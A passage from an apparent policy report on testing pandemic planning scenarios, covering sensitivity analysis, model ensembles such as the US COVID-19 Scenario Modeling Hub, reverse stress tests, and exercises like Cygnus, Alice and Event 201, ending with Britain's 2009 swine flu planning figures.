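| Share of people who fall ill | 40% | 20% | 12,000 | 50% | 30,000 |
| Share of ill people who need hospital | 3% | 1% | 8,000 | 5% | 40,000 |
| Share of patients who arrive in the busiest week | 20% | 7% | 8,400 | 32% | 38,400 |

The beds run out in every case, so the conclusion passes this test. But combining any two of the low values brings the number of patients below 5,000. Testing assumptions one at a time can therefore make a conclusion look more reliable than it is, so builders should also test them in pairs.

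*Influenza A/H3N2 epidemiology in England during the 2025 to 2026 season* compares nine alternative scenarios with a baseline fitted to the 2022–23 season. Five lower immunity, in the whole population or only in children, two make the virus spread more easily, and two start the epidemic earlier. The paper then varies each key parameter over a range, which shows whether its effect grows steadily or jumps at some value.

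Testing a scenario can't show how much an assumption matters if the builder holds it fixed. Gavish and Huppert (2026), in *Transforming pandemic influenza antiviral stockpiling using a capacity-based approach*, modelled demand for hospital beds in an influenza pandemic and found that their conclusions barely depended on five parameters. Part of that stability arose because they tuned the model to match the length of the wave in official plans, which is six weeks for the United States and 15 for Britain. The length of the wave matters a great deal to hospitals, so a planner would want to vary it as well.

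### Agreement between independent models

To test whether a result depends on one team's choices, planners give the same written scenario to several modelling teams, who work without seeing each other's results. A reasonable pass mark is that the options rank in the same order in every model. The size of the effect can differ between models, as long as planners report the full range.

Disagreement between models is often more useful than agreement, because it can expose a gap in the scenario. In the thirteenth round of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, teams assumed the same average duration of immunity and the same minimum level of protection, but their projections still diverged widely. Some models were very sensitive to exactly how immunity faded to that minimum, which the designers had not specified closely enough.

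Agreement between teams is weaker evidence when they fit their models to the same data and follow the same instructions, as they usually do. In mid-2021, nine teams in the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub projected the effect of the Delta variant. According to *Projected resurgence of COVID-19 in the United States in July—December 2021*, the scenarios assumed specified, constant levels of vaccine protection, and little was known then about how well vaccines worked against Delta or how quickly protection faded. The projections missed the size of the wave, probably in part because protection faded faster than anyone expected. More teams would not have corrected this, because they would have been given the same assumption.

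### Hiding a past outbreak

Builders can test their method by removing one past outbreak from the data, rebuilding the range with the same rules and checking whether the removed outbreak falls inside it. As with experts' ranges, 90% ranges should contain about nine in ten of the outbreaks removed this way.

The example below uses a deliberately simple rule. The range for the fatality ratio runs from a third of the lowest past value to three times the highest. The past values come from the British influenza estimates and the Hallett inquiry's list, using midpoints where those sources give a range. They include the inquiry's estimate of about 0.2% for the 1889 pandemic. The COVID-19 figure is a share of all infections, so it is slightly low compared with the others.

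| Hidden outbreak | Fatality ratio | Range from all the other outbreaks | Inside? | Range from earlier outbreaks only | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 influenza | 2% | 0.003–100% | Yes | 0.07–0.6% | No |
| 1957 influenza | 0.15% | 0.003–100% | Yes | 0.07–6% | Yes |
| 1968 influenza | 0.3% | 0.003–100% | Yes | 0.05–6% | Yes |
| SARS | 9.6% | 0.003–100% | Yes | 0.05–6% | No |
| 2009 influenza | 0.01% | 0.05–100% | No | 0.05–29% | No |
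| MERS | 34.3% | 0.003–29% | No | 0.003–29% | No |
| COVID-19 | 0.9% | 0.003–100% | Yes | 0.003–100% | Yes |

When the rule uses all the other outbreaks, its 90% ranges cover five of the seven. This is acceptable, because a sound method would miss two or more about 15% of the time. When the rule uses only earlier outbreaks, its ranges cover only three of the seven, and a sound method would miss four or more only about 0.3% of the time.

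SARS passes the easier version because the data include MERS, which appeared ten years later and so was unknown to anyone planning in 2001. Hindsight can also affect the choice of figures, because builders who know the outcome can find a defensible choice that produces it. If they use the inquiry's 2.5–10% for 1918 instead of the British 2%, the upper limit for 2002 rises to about 19% and SARS passes both versions.

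COVID-19 passes both versions, but a range of 0.003% to 100% would cover almost any disease, so the test also needs a limit on the range's width. One option is to require a range narrow enough to rule out at least one of the plans under consideration. A test of fatality ratios also cannot detect the kind of surprise that COVID-19 brought. Planners who had used SARS as their model were unprepared for a coronavirus that spread widely among people without symptoms, and its fatality was not what surprised them.

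The same exercise with hospital beds illustrates how large a miss can be. Gavish and Huppert converted deaths in three influenza pandemics into modern US bed demand, assuming that 10% of hospital patients die and that each patient stays four days. Their results imply peaks of no more than about 150,000 beds for the 1957 and 1968 pandemics and well over a million for 1918. A planner who knew only the two later pandemics would have had to widen the range roughly tenfold to include 1918.

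Builders can reduce hindsight bias by fixing their rule in writing first and using only documents from before the hidden outbreak. They can also use simulated outbreaks, because the forecaster need not know the outcome. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* tests forecasts this way. *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* instead uses simulated outbreaks to make forecasts, then checks them against real US data on COVID-19. Its ranges for one to four weeks ahead contained about the right share of outcomes, but those at 80% and above were slightly too narrow. The widest ranges matter most in planning for a worst case. Simulated outbreaks also include only the kinds of disease that someone thought to simulate.

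### Working back from a failure

A reverse stress test starts with a failure and looks for the mildest outbreak that would cause it. Bank regulators use the same technique to find what would bankrupt a lender. Health planners define the failure of a health system as a number, work backwards through the model to find the outbreaks that would reach it, and compare those outbreaks with the historical record.

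Suppose 500 of the 5,000 free beds in the harbour fever country are critical-care beds and, as in the British planning figures, a quarter of hospital patients need critical care for ten days. If a fifth of all patients arrive in the busiest week, the critical-care beds fill when the epidemic sends a total of about 7,000 people to hospital. Several different outbreaks would produce 7,000 admissions, and the worst case has 120,000, or 17 times as many.

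| Share of the population that falls ill | Share of ill people who need hospital |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.18% |
| 10% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 1.4% |
| 2.3% | 3% |

"Mildest" therefore needs a definition, such as the fewest people ill or the lowest share of patients needing hospital. The 2009 influenza pandemic made 5–10% of people in Britain ill. An outbreak that widespread would fill the critical-care beds if between 0.7% and 1.4% of patients needed hospital care. Planners can compare that range with what doctors know about pneumonia. The test has no built-in pass mark, but a breaking point well inside the range of past outbreaks is a warning sign.

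Gavish and Huppert provide the figures for a similar calculation in the United States, although they do not call it a reverse stress test. Using evidence from COVID-19, they treat more than 150,000 extra patients a day as collapse. They model a six-week wave that makes 25% of people ill. At its peak, the wave requires about 210,000 beds if 1.25% of ill people need hospital care, and about 2 million if 12% do. Demand rises in proportion to the share who need hospital care, so the collapse point is a share of about 0.9%, below the 1.25% in the CDC's "moderate" scenario. If every patient received antiviral drugs, and these reduced admissions by 30–60% as Gavish and Huppert assume, the collapse point would rise only to between 1.3% and 2.2%.

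An independent estimate is close to this. If 0.9% of the 25% who fall ill need hospital care, that is 0.22% of the whole population. *Evaluation of the Anticipated Burden of COVID-19 on Hospital-Based Healthcare Services*, from April 2020, calculated that hospitals in half of US states would run out of beds if less than 0.2% of the state's population needed one in a month. The match is partly luck, because the two calculations use different periods and different definitions of running out.

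Specialised hospitals can fill up much earlier than the national bed total suggests. *Inpatient Capacity at Children's Hospitals during Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 Outbreak, United States* found that 34 children's hospitals were 95% full in the autumn of 2009, and that fewer than one extra admission for every ten beds would have filled them. The pandemic was mild, and the same hospitals had been even fuller in the previous influenza season.

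The choice of failure also affects which outbreaks the test finds. *Construction of a demand and capacity model for intensive care*, which modelled England's hospitals during COVID-19, estimated that critical-care capacity affects deaths more when demand slightly exceeds supply, while ward capacity affects them more when demand far exceeds supply. Planners who test for a shortage of only one kind of bed could miss a shortage of the other.

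### Outside challenge

In a red-team review, people who had no part in building the scenario look for flaws in it. The Hallett inquiry recommended that governments in the UK bring in red teams from outside the civil service to guard against groupthink. This goes further than the National Risk Register's review panels, whose members start from the officials' draft.

Before seeing the draft harbour fever scenario, each member of a red team could describe an outbreak that fits the brief and would cause serious harm. The team would then read the scenario, pick out the outbreaks it does not cover and work out how the current plan would perform in each. A mosquito specialist might describe a fever that never passes directly between people, which would make masks and school closures useless. The builders would have to answer every challenge in writing, by changing the scenario, adding another or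 explaining why they left the outbreak out.

The scenario passes review when the red team accepts the answer to each challenge as reasonable, even if its members still disagree. Finding no gaps is poor evidence that none exist, particularly if the ministry chose reviewers with the same training as the scenario's builders. It helps to record the team members' areas of expertise, as with an expert panel.

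### How the US Hub's projections turned out

The Hub provides the best evidence on how well carefully built scenarios perform. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) covers its first 16 rounds, which ran from February 2021 to November 2022. The evaluation excludes a practice round and one that the Omicron variant made out of date before its release. In each of the other 14, between four and nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for 12 to 52 weeks. The Hub averaged the teams' probabilities (a linear pool), and from the fourth round it dropped the highest and lowest values first.

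The evaluators first checked whether the true value of each uncertain factor fell between the scenarios' low and high assumptions. They found data for 19 factors, and 14 of those passed, typically because vaccination or a variant's properties stayed within the assumed limits. But in seven of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios did not include took over, on average 22 weeks into the projections.

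To judge the models fairly, they looked for scenarios whose assumptions had been close to what happened. They discarded every week after an unanticipated variant passed 50% of US infections, which removed 79 of 400 projection weeks. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenario nearest to the actual vaccination figures and the measured properties of the variant, or two scenarios when the data could not show which was closer. This left 292 weeks.

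In those weeks, the Hub's 95% ranges contained the true figure 79% of the time for cases, 80% for admissions and 78% for deaths. Howerton and colleagues call this near the target, although the ranges missed about four times as often as they should have. Individual teams' ranges typically contained the true figure only 40–42% of the time.

They also compared the Hub with simpler sources using the weighted interval score, which penalises ranges for being wide and for missing the truth.

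| The Hub compared with | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming that current levels continue | 46% better | 39% better | 58% better |
| Forecasts made four weeks ahead | 48% worse | 41% worse | About twice as bad |

The second comparison puts the Hub at a disadvantage, because a forecast made four weeks ahead uses much more recent data than a projection made six months ahead. But once the outcome was known, the evaluators picked the scenarios closest to it, which gave the Hub an advantage that the forecasters did not have.

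The Hub was weak at projecting the epidemic's direction. Its central projection correctly labelled weeks as rising, flat or falling 43% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. It caught only 24% of the increases, which are what hospitals most need warning of. The upper part of the projected range caught 46% of them but gave more false alarms.

The Hub's projections were worst for Delta, missing the timing and size of the wave even though the scenarios had assumed roughly the right transmissibility. Howerton and colleagues suggest that this was because vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast, Delta had a different serial interval and severity, and people relaxed during the summer lull. The thirteenth round, on fading immunity and a hypothetical variant, also did badly. The Hub did best in the first Omicron wave, when early data on the variant were already available from South Africa.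 Planning for Disease X would probably be more like the Delta rounds than the Omicron ones, because planners would have no earlier wave elsewhere to learn from.

### Separating bad scenarios from bad models

Picking the scenario closest to what happened can hide a model's errors. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (Howerton and Lessler, 2025) explains that a projection can miss because the world did not follow the scenario or because the model was wrong, and that the two errors can cancel out. Suppose a model projects 1,000 admissions if 30% of people are vaccinated. Coverage actually reaches 40% and there are 1,000 admissions, so the model looks perfect. If 30% coverage would have led to 1,500 admissions, the model's projection was 500 too low, and the higher vaccination hid the error.

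Howerton and Lessler tested three ways of estimating models' errors in a simulation with 50 places, where they knew what would have happened under each scenario. Judging only the closest scenario gave biased estimates. Rerunning each model with the vaccination level that actually occurred gave better estimates and reproduced the true spread of errors in 14 of 20 tests. Using differences between places to estimate what the untried scenarios would have produced was also better, and reproduced the true spread in 10 of 20. Both of these methods need a measurable factor that varies between places, so they recommend writing the evaluation plan while designing the scenarios, which planners for Disease X could do now.

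In *Ensemble2*, Bay, St-Onge and colleagues (2024) avoid choosing between scenarios. For ten of the Hub's rounds, they merged the four scenarios into one projection by taking their median at each point in the range, and found the result well calibrated overall. The method works only when the true outcome lies between the scenarios, and a bad score does not show whether the scenarios or the models were wrong.

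### The Hub's successors

Later rounds repeat the pattern of sound totals and poor timing. For April 2024 to April 2025, nine teams projected COVID-19 under three vaccination policies and two rates of viral change. *Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025* (Loo, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports that, under the policy the country adopted, the 95% ranges for weekly deaths contained close to 95% of the true figures. Every scenario put the main peak in December or January, but the largest wave came in August. In the scenarios, the virus evolved at a steady rate, whereas in reality an unusually immune-evasive variant appeared in summer and a much less evasive one in winter.

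Bi, Bandekar and colleagues (2025), in *Annual Hospitalizations for COVID-19, Influenza, and Respiratory Syncytial Virus, United States, 2023–2024*, found something similar in their own projections for the previous winter. The projections captured the combined peak of the three viruses but missed COVID-19's several waves. Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) is easier to project because its season is steadier. In *Scenario Projections of Respiratory Syncytial Virus Hospitalizations Averted Due to New Immunizations*, the central estimate for King County, Washington, was only slightly too high and too late.

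In *Adaptive multi-model ensembles for improved epidemic projections and decision support*, Fiandrino, Paolotti and colleagues (2026) took the Hub's influenza projections for the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25 and repeatedly selected the simulated epidemics that best matched incoming hospital data. This made the projections more accurate and identified the most likely scenarios early in each season. Planners could prepare a large set of simulated epidemics for each route of spread and narrow it in the same way once Disease X appeared.

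The vaccination results in these studies are harder to check than the totals. Loo and colleagues projected that, if the virus changed quickly, recommending vaccination for everyone would prevent about 104,000 admissions compared with no recommendation. The country did recommend it, so nobody could observe how many admissions there would have been without the recommendation.

### Can anyone test whether a scenario is plausible?

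A scenario could pass every test described here and still describe the wrong event. Harbour fever has consistent numbers, believable biology and a known breaking point, but none of this would help if Disease X spread through mosquitoes. Passing the tests also doesn't show how likely the scenario is. The Hub's teams were studying a virus that laboratories monitored every week, and a variant outside their scenarios still became dominant in half the rounds.

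People who build scenarios disagree about whether plausibility can be tested. Some call a scenario plausible if its probability is above a cutoff, a claim that evidence can support or undermine. The UK government takes this position when it gives Disease X a 5–25% chance over five years. The forecasting sets that Runge and colleagues describe give this view some support, as does Fiandrino and colleagues' use of incoming data to pick out the most likely influenza scenarios.

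Others treat plausibility as a judgement about whether a story is coherent. UKHSA's refusal to score Disease X and the Oxford approach's avoidance of probabilities both fit this view. Its supporters can point out that detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. "A pandemic fills the hospitals" is less vivid than "a virus from a port city spreads silently and fills the hospitals", but it must be at least as probable, because it covers the port city case and every other way a pandemic could fill the hospitals. A reviewer's plausibility score may therefore reflect only how well the story is told.

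The disagreement depends on whether there will ever be enough outcomes to check the scores. Influenza seasons provide them every year, but nobody can wait long enough for a worst-case pandemic. Assessors can still be tested as a group across many hazards. If they put ten independent risks in the 5–25% band, anything from none to three occurring within five years would be an ordinary result. Six or more would be a reason to doubt their scoring, because that would happen only about 2% of the time even if every risk were at the top of the band. Such a test would give some evidence about their general judgement, but much less about their scoring of a disease unlike any they had scored before.

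It is much easier to show that a scenario is implausible than to show that it is plausible. An impossible attack rate is enough to reject a scenario, but passing any number of checks does not show that the event is likely. Planners could therefore describe a scenario that passes as "not ruled out" and list the tests it passed, so that a minister does not take "plausible" to mean "likely".

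## Testing plans against the scenario in exercises

Once a scenario has passed these tests, planners can use it to test their plans. They can calculate whether a country has too few hospital beds, but not whether a duty doctor knows whom to call or whether two ministries each expect the other to close the schools. To find that out, they run a simulation exercise, in which the people who would handle a real emergency respond to a fictional one.

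### Turning a scenario into an exercise

WHO sorts exercises into four types. The definitions below follow its *SIMEX Fact Sheet* and its emergency manual for staff, and the examples come from harbour fever.

| Type | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Talk through the scenario in an informal discussion with a facilitator | Officials discuss who would close the port's schools |
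| Drill | Practise one procedure, often repeatedly, under supervision | Nurses put on and take off protective clothing |
| Functional | Respond under time pressure, without sending anyone into the field | The ministry, laboratory and port hospital exchange calls and reports for a day |
| Full-scale | Move real staff and equipment, often over several days | Ambulances take actors to a hospital, which opens an extra ward |

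A tabletop exercise is cheap and good at exposing gaps in a plan, but players can simply say they have opened a ward. Only a full-scale exercise shows whether the ward has enough nurses and oxygen.

Organisers release the scenario in pieces called injects. An inject might be a laboratory result, a phone call from a worried mayor or a false rumour online, and a good one forces participants to make a decision. In the three injects below, harbour fever spreads at its worst-case rate, with cases doubling every four days.

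| Day | Inject | Decision for the players | What evaluators record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The port hospital reports 60 patients, two of them nurses | Must their contacts stay at home, and who can order it? | Time until someone names the person with the legal power |
| 20 | About 1,900 people have fallen ill in four days, and parents are keeping children at home | Should schools close, and what will the public hear? | Whether every agency gives the same answer |
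| 44 | Patients fill about 4,600 of the 5,000 free beds | Who gets the last beds? | Whether a written rule exists and staff can find it |

At this rate, another 7,400 patients would need beds in the four days after the last inject, so the decision will be much harder for players who postpone it.

Controllers send the players injects and play people outside the room, such as journalists. Evaluators compare the players' actions with criteria the organisers wrote beforehand, while observers watch without taking part. Afterwards, the organisers write a report that turns each finding into an action. Each action needs an owner, a deadline and a way to check that it worked, because a phrase like "improve contact tracing" doesn't specify who should do what. WHO's *Developing and conducting simulation exercises*, a guide to testing influenza plans, includes a final step in which countries use the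 results to revise the plan.

### Exercise Alice

On 15 February 2016, 32 people from England's health department, health service and public health agency met in London to discuss an imagined outbreak of MERS, with six observers and five controllers. According to Public Health England's report on the exercise, *Exercise Alice* (2016), the scenario began with 60 travellers returning from Saudi Arabia. Ten days later, three of them went to different hospitals with flu-like symptoms. By the afternoon session, there were 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts.

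The players agreed on who would be in charge and how to treat patients, but not on what to do with contacts who felt well. Some thought enforced quarantine impractical and legally doubtful. Others wanted to study South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during its MERS outbreak the year before. The group discussed housing contacts in hotels, as South Korea had. The players also questioned the official definition of a close contact, which required more than 15 minutes face to face with a patient who already had symptoms.

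The report listed 12 actions, including a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation, a briefing on South Korea and a way to scale up testing, but its "Action allocation" column is blank. Hallett found that the health department was responsible for filling it in and never did. Officials partly carried out some actions but completed neither the South Korea briefing nor the quarantine plan. Separately, the department had already paused its work on East Asian quarantine methods to save staff time.

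One action, a video on protective equipment, was dropped. In reply to a freedom of information request, UKHSA (2023) stated that the video was outside Public Health England's remit, although the agency had run the exercise and written the list of actions. Officials first gave a minister the report on 1 December 2020, after somebody had requested it under freedom of information law, according to an answer in the UK Parliament.

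### Exercise Cygnus

Eight months after Alice, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day test of Britain's response to pandemic influenza. They came from 13 government departments, the health services, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, which are partnerships of councils, emergency services and others that plan for disasters in their area. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) describes a functional exercise in all but name, since players mostly worked from their usual places and communicated by phone and email. Four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee, set the timetable, and real ministers attended. Eight people posing as journalists rang press offices and published stories based on the replies.

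The exercise began in the seventh week of Britain's simulated epidemic, with a vaccine on order but not yet available. The scenario assumed that 25–40% of people would fall ill and about 1.5% of them would die. In a population of about 66 million, that is 250,000 to 400,000 deaths, consistent with the 200,000 to 400,000 that players planned for. The report called this close to the worst case, but the current worst case is 840,000 deaths, more than twice the top figure.

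The evaluators concluded that Britain's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Local responders doubted that care homes could take the patients hospitals planned to discharge. Participants considered mass burials and rationing treatment across the whole population without any evidence about how the public would react. Some forums depended on a few specialists, such as experts in managing mass deaths, whom every area would need at once in a real pandemic.

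In response to Cygnus, officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board in March 2017. Its work plan covered social care, staff absence, mortuaries and a draft pandemic bill, which the Coronavirus Act 2020 later drew on. A committee of ministers had also asked for work on keeping non-essential workers at home, on different kinds of pandemic and on more radical ways to slow transmission, but Hallett found that the board's plan left out all three. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018.

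The Department of Health and Social Care's *About Exercise Cygnus* states that the government accepted all 22 recommendations and had "taken forward" actions on each. This is compatible with Hallett's account, because officials can take an action forward for years without completing it. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that he had found the board's existence reassuring.

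### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran its own influenza exercise in stages. A presentation by the City of Chicago (2019) lists a tabletop for HHS staff in January 2019, another for Chicago and Illinois in April, a seminar for federal agencies in May and a four-day functional exercise in August. In the scenario, the bird influenza virus H7N9 had begun to spread steadily between people.

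The outbreak started in China, and tourists carried it abroad. By the time officials declared a pandemic, 47 days after the first outbreak, they expected 110 million Americans to fall ill, 7.7 million to need hospital care and 586,000 to die. That is about a third of the population, with 7% of those who fell ill going to hospital and 0.5% dying. The hospital share is nearly twice the 4% in Britain's worst case, and the fatality ratio is about a fifth of Britain's.

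*Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded* (2020), a New York Times investigation republished by Pulse Uganda, drew on an October 2019 draft report about the Crimson Contagion exercise. During the exercise, federal agencies competed over who was in charge, and state officials and hospitals struggled to learn what equipment was in the national stockpile. The findings in HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) begin with legal powers, funding and planning.

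HuffPost, citing the same investigation, reported that the administration did little about many of the lessons. It also had little time, because doctors confirmed the first American case of COVID-19 in January 2020, the date on HHS's final report and five months after the last exercise. Officials could have settled who was in charge in those five months, but they could not have rebuilt the stockpile.

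### Clade X and Event 201

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security designed its exercises for more powerful people who had less time. In Clade X, held in Washington on 15 May 2018, current and former senior officials and politicians played advisers to the president. In the scenario, terrorists released a new respiratory virus with no vaccine, and it had killed 150 million people worldwide by the end of the exercise. Players had to decide whether to ban travel and who should get the first doses of a vaccine.

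The organisers made six recommendations after the exercise, including developing the ability to make vaccines for new diseases within months and a national plan for using every American hospital and clinic in a catastrophe. No agency had commissioned the exercise, so none was obliged to respond to them. That same month, the White House merged its National Security Council's global health security team into a larger office.

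The Center ran Event 201 with the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation in New York on 18 October 2019. Fifteen leaders from business, government and public health played a board advising on the response to a pandemic. In the scenario, a new coronavirus passed from bats to pigs to farmers in Brazil, then spread worldwide, partly through people with mild symptoms, and killed 65 million people in 18 months. The players discussed how to share scarce medical supplies, keep trade and travel going, support the economy and respond to false information. The organisers published seven recommendations for cooperation between governments and companies in January 2020, after the COVID-19 outbreak had begun.

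When COVID-19 appeared, people claimed online that Event 201 had predicted the pandemic or that its organisers had planned it. They pointed to its date, about ten weeks before Chinese officials reported the first cluster of patients, and to the use of a coronavirus. But SARS and MERS had already made a coronavirus an obvious candidate. WHO had put both diseases on its 2018 priority list, and British officials had used MERS in Exercise Alice three years before Event 201.

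The organisers needed a scenario with a disease severe enough to create problems that governments and companies could solve only together, and another severe respiratory virus would have worked as well. The scenario would have been a poor forecast of COVID-19, which did not start on Brazilian pig farms and had caused about 4 million recorded deaths after 18 months. The Center said publicly in January 2020 that it had made no prediction and that its model's inputs did not match the new virus.

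The coincidence is also less striking alongside the other exercises. Between 2016 and 2019, Alice and Event 201 used coronaviruses, Cygnus and Crimson Contagion used influenza, and Clade X used a virus from another family. If influenza had caused the next pandemic, people could have made the same accusation about Crimson Contagion.

### Exercises since COVID-19

Britain's next national exercise, Pegasus, avoided some of Cygnus's limitations. Organisers first ran a tabletop exercise called Solaris with 17 local resilience forums. According to The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium*, the forums' feedback cited inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources. Organisers planned to use this feedback in designing the Pegasus scenario. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) describes that scenario as an outbreak of a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses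 usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Every government department took part in the exercise, which ran on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025. The three days covered the emergence of the disease, attempts to contain it and efforts to limit the damage.

Players could therefore practise stopping an outbreak as well as living with one. But three separate days can't show how staff would cope with months of work. A later phase was to test recovery, and in January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that it would take place in the summer, with a report in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). DHSC used early findings in its 2026 strategy without waiting for that report. According to the trade magazine National Health Executive, the strategy's measures include larger stocks of laboratory chemicals and a bigger service for mass testing and contact tracing,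 which Alice's players had asked for on a smaller scale in 2016.

WHO has concentrated on cooperation between countries. Its first Exercise Polaris, in April 2025, used a fictional virus and involved more than 15 countries. Emergency Services Ireland's *Simulated Response Exercise Prepares for Tomorrow's Emergencies* (2026) reports that Polaris II, on 22 and 23 April 2026, involved 26 countries and territories and 600 experts and used a fictional bacterium. Each country activated its own emergency structure. The change to a bacterium is useful because planners who think only of viruses may forget to check antibiotic supplies. According to WHO (2026), Polaris II built on recommendations that countries made after the first exercise.

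Polaris is now part of HorizonX, a multi-year programme in which WHO (2026) plans cycles of increasingly complex exercises, from tabletops to full-scale simulations. In an earlier description, WHO focused the programme on diseases that pass from animals to people and tied it to the 7-1-7 targets, which allow seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to report it and seven days to complete the first response. Evaluators can time exercises against these targets. WHO plans to launch HorizonX globally on 7 December 2026 (*Global Launch of HorizonX*, 2026).

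CEPI's *Indonesia steps up Southeast Asia’s outbreak preparedness with pandemic simulation exercise* (2026) describes a two-day tabletop exercise on vaccine development that CEPI hosted with Indonesia's health ministry in Jakarta, starting on 3 September. In the scenario, a virus called "Nipah-X" spread from livestock to people and then through an international music festival. More than 120 experts discussed how Indonesia could develop a vaccine within 100 days of identifying the virus, about a third of the time the first COVID-19 vaccines took. Officials from Malaysia, Singapore and Australia observed.

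Indonesia's health minister said the Nipah-X exercise was stress-testing the country's rapid tests and genome sequencing. A tabletop exercise can show who would send samples where, but not how many samples the machines could process in a day. Nipah-X also belonged to a known virus family, and a Disease X from a neglected family would be a harder test of the 100-day target.

### Do exercises improve readiness?

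Most studies of exercises rely on participants' opinions of the exercise or on knowledge tests given before and after it. Participants usually report that they learned something and feel more confident, but they can feel more confident without being more competent. These studies also often have no comparison group, and follow-up is typically short.

Players' satisfaction with an exercise can mean little. In Exercise Alice, 21 of the 32 players returned feedback forms, and all 21 agreed that the exercise had achieved its aim and highlighted important areas for development. They may well have been right, but no one had been assigned responsibility for the resulting actions.

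Comparing organisations that exercised with others that did not provides a control group, but the organisations that volunteered may already be better prepared. Eight of the 42 local resilience forums in England and Wales took part in Cygnus, and six of those eight had exercised their influenza plans since 2014. If the eight had later done better against COVID-19, nobody could have known whether Cygnus was the reason. The groups are also small. If 70% of forums that exercised and 50% of the rest would handle an emergency well, comparing eight with 34 would detect the difference only about one time in five.

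Repeating the same exercise lets evaluators see whether an organisation improves, although players may simply learn what the organisers will ask. Unannounced drills with a measured outcome avoid much of this problem. In 2016, New York City's health department sent actors with symptoms suggesting measles or MERS into 49 emergency departments. Staff masked and isolated them in 78% of 95 drills. These drills measured readiness directly but didn't show whether it was due to earlier exercises.

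Real emergencies would provide the most convincing evidence, but they differ in too many ways to compare easily. South Korea responded quickly to COVID-19 after spending on laboratories and isolation rooms, but it did so because of a real MERS outbreak, not an exercise. Reports written after emergencies and exercises don't provide convincing evidence either. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, say that these reports follow no standard method and that fear of legal liability and political consequences can discourage candour.

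A health ministry could produce better evidence by choosing at random which areas exercise this year and which wait until next year, then giving all of them the same unannounced drill. With 21 areas in each group, a pass-or-fail measure would reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 50% to almost 90%. Timing a task, such as how long an area takes to reach 100 contacts, could detect a smaller one. Until a ministry runs such a trial, the case for exercises is that they find specific faults. Cygnus found many, and planners can recognise a fault such as a missing plan without a trial.

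### How an exercise misleads

An exercise can only reveal faults in a plan that would matter in its scenario. Cygnus simulated an influenza pandemic, which Britain's strategy covered, and concentrated on the phases for treating patients and keeping services running. Antiviral drugs were in the stockpile and a vaccine was on order, as the plan assumed. Players could discover that the plan was hard to carry out, but not that it was for the wrong disease. To avoid this, someone who did not write the plan should choose the scenario, and at least one exercise should simulate an outbreak in which an important part of the plan is useless.

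When an exercise starts matters just as much. Cygnus began too late for players to practise stopping the virus, while Alice ended at 50 cases. Between those stages, an outbreak is too big for a few specialists to handle but still small enough to contain. Hallett found that no UK exercise before COVID-19 had covered this period for a new disease. Nobody had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns. A harbour fever exercise that covered days 1 and 44 but skipped day 20 would have the same gap.

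Exercises also tend to rely on capacity that would not exist in a real pandemic. During Cygnus, Public Health England's emergency managers attended the meetings of every participating forum in their area, and one said they could not do so if all the forums were active. The exercise stopped each night. In an earlier exercise, on Ebola in 2015, hospital centres were confident about treating one patient but raised serious concerns about treating several.

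Organisers can test capacity without involving the whole country. For example, they could run one laboratory at its planned emergency rate for two days and check whether the supplier could serve every other laboratory at the same time. If a reverse stress test has shown the level of demand at which the system breaks, they can set the exercise's demand just above it.

Exercises can also miss faults because of who takes part. Hallett's inquiry asked two specialists in health inequality to examine material from 12 exercises, and they found no mention of the particular needs of vulnerable people. England's council leaders first heard of Exercise Alice in the autumn of 2022. Their association told the inquiry that knowing about quarantine earlier would have changed local planning.

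Finally, holding an exercise can become a substitute for fixing the problems it reveals. In 2003, after Britain's first SARS case, players in Exercise Shipshape raised contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment and spare hospital capacity. All four came up again in Exercise Alice 13 years later. Hallett concluded that exercises and reports had become "an end in themselves". A government can reduce this risk by publishing each report with a list of who must fix each problem and by when, and by starting the next exercise with the problems found in the last one.

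## How earlier planning scenarios compared with the pandemics that followed

Pandemics have tested Britain's official scenarios twice. In 2009, officials had planned for the right kind of disease, influenza, but their published worst case had about 140 times as many deaths as the final toll. In 2020, they had planned for an influenza pandemic and a small outbreak of a new disease, but the country faced a coronavirus pandemic.

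### Swine flu in 2009

Swine flu reached Britain on 27 April 2009. The government's 2007 planning framework, which officials wrote with a deadly bird flu in mind, had an upper planning figure of 750,000 deaths. Early reports from Mexico were alarming, with 149 deaths among 878 reported cases, but laboratories had confirmed the new virus in only 18 of those deaths. Hine (2010) reviewed the response for ministers in *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* after almost 100 interviews and traced how the figures changed.

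By mid-May, SAGE thought that the virus's case fatality rate was near the lower end of a range from 0.2% to 1.4%. In late June it urgently asked its modellers for new planning figures, and officials published three sets.

| Published | Share of people who could fall ill | Worst-case deaths | Deaths so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | 30% | 65,000 | 10 (by 6 July) |
| 3 September | 30% | 19,000 | 60 (by 21 August) |
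| 22 October | 12% | 1,000 more | 137 (by 29 October) |

The final count, in March 2010, was 457, though some deaths probably went unrecognised.

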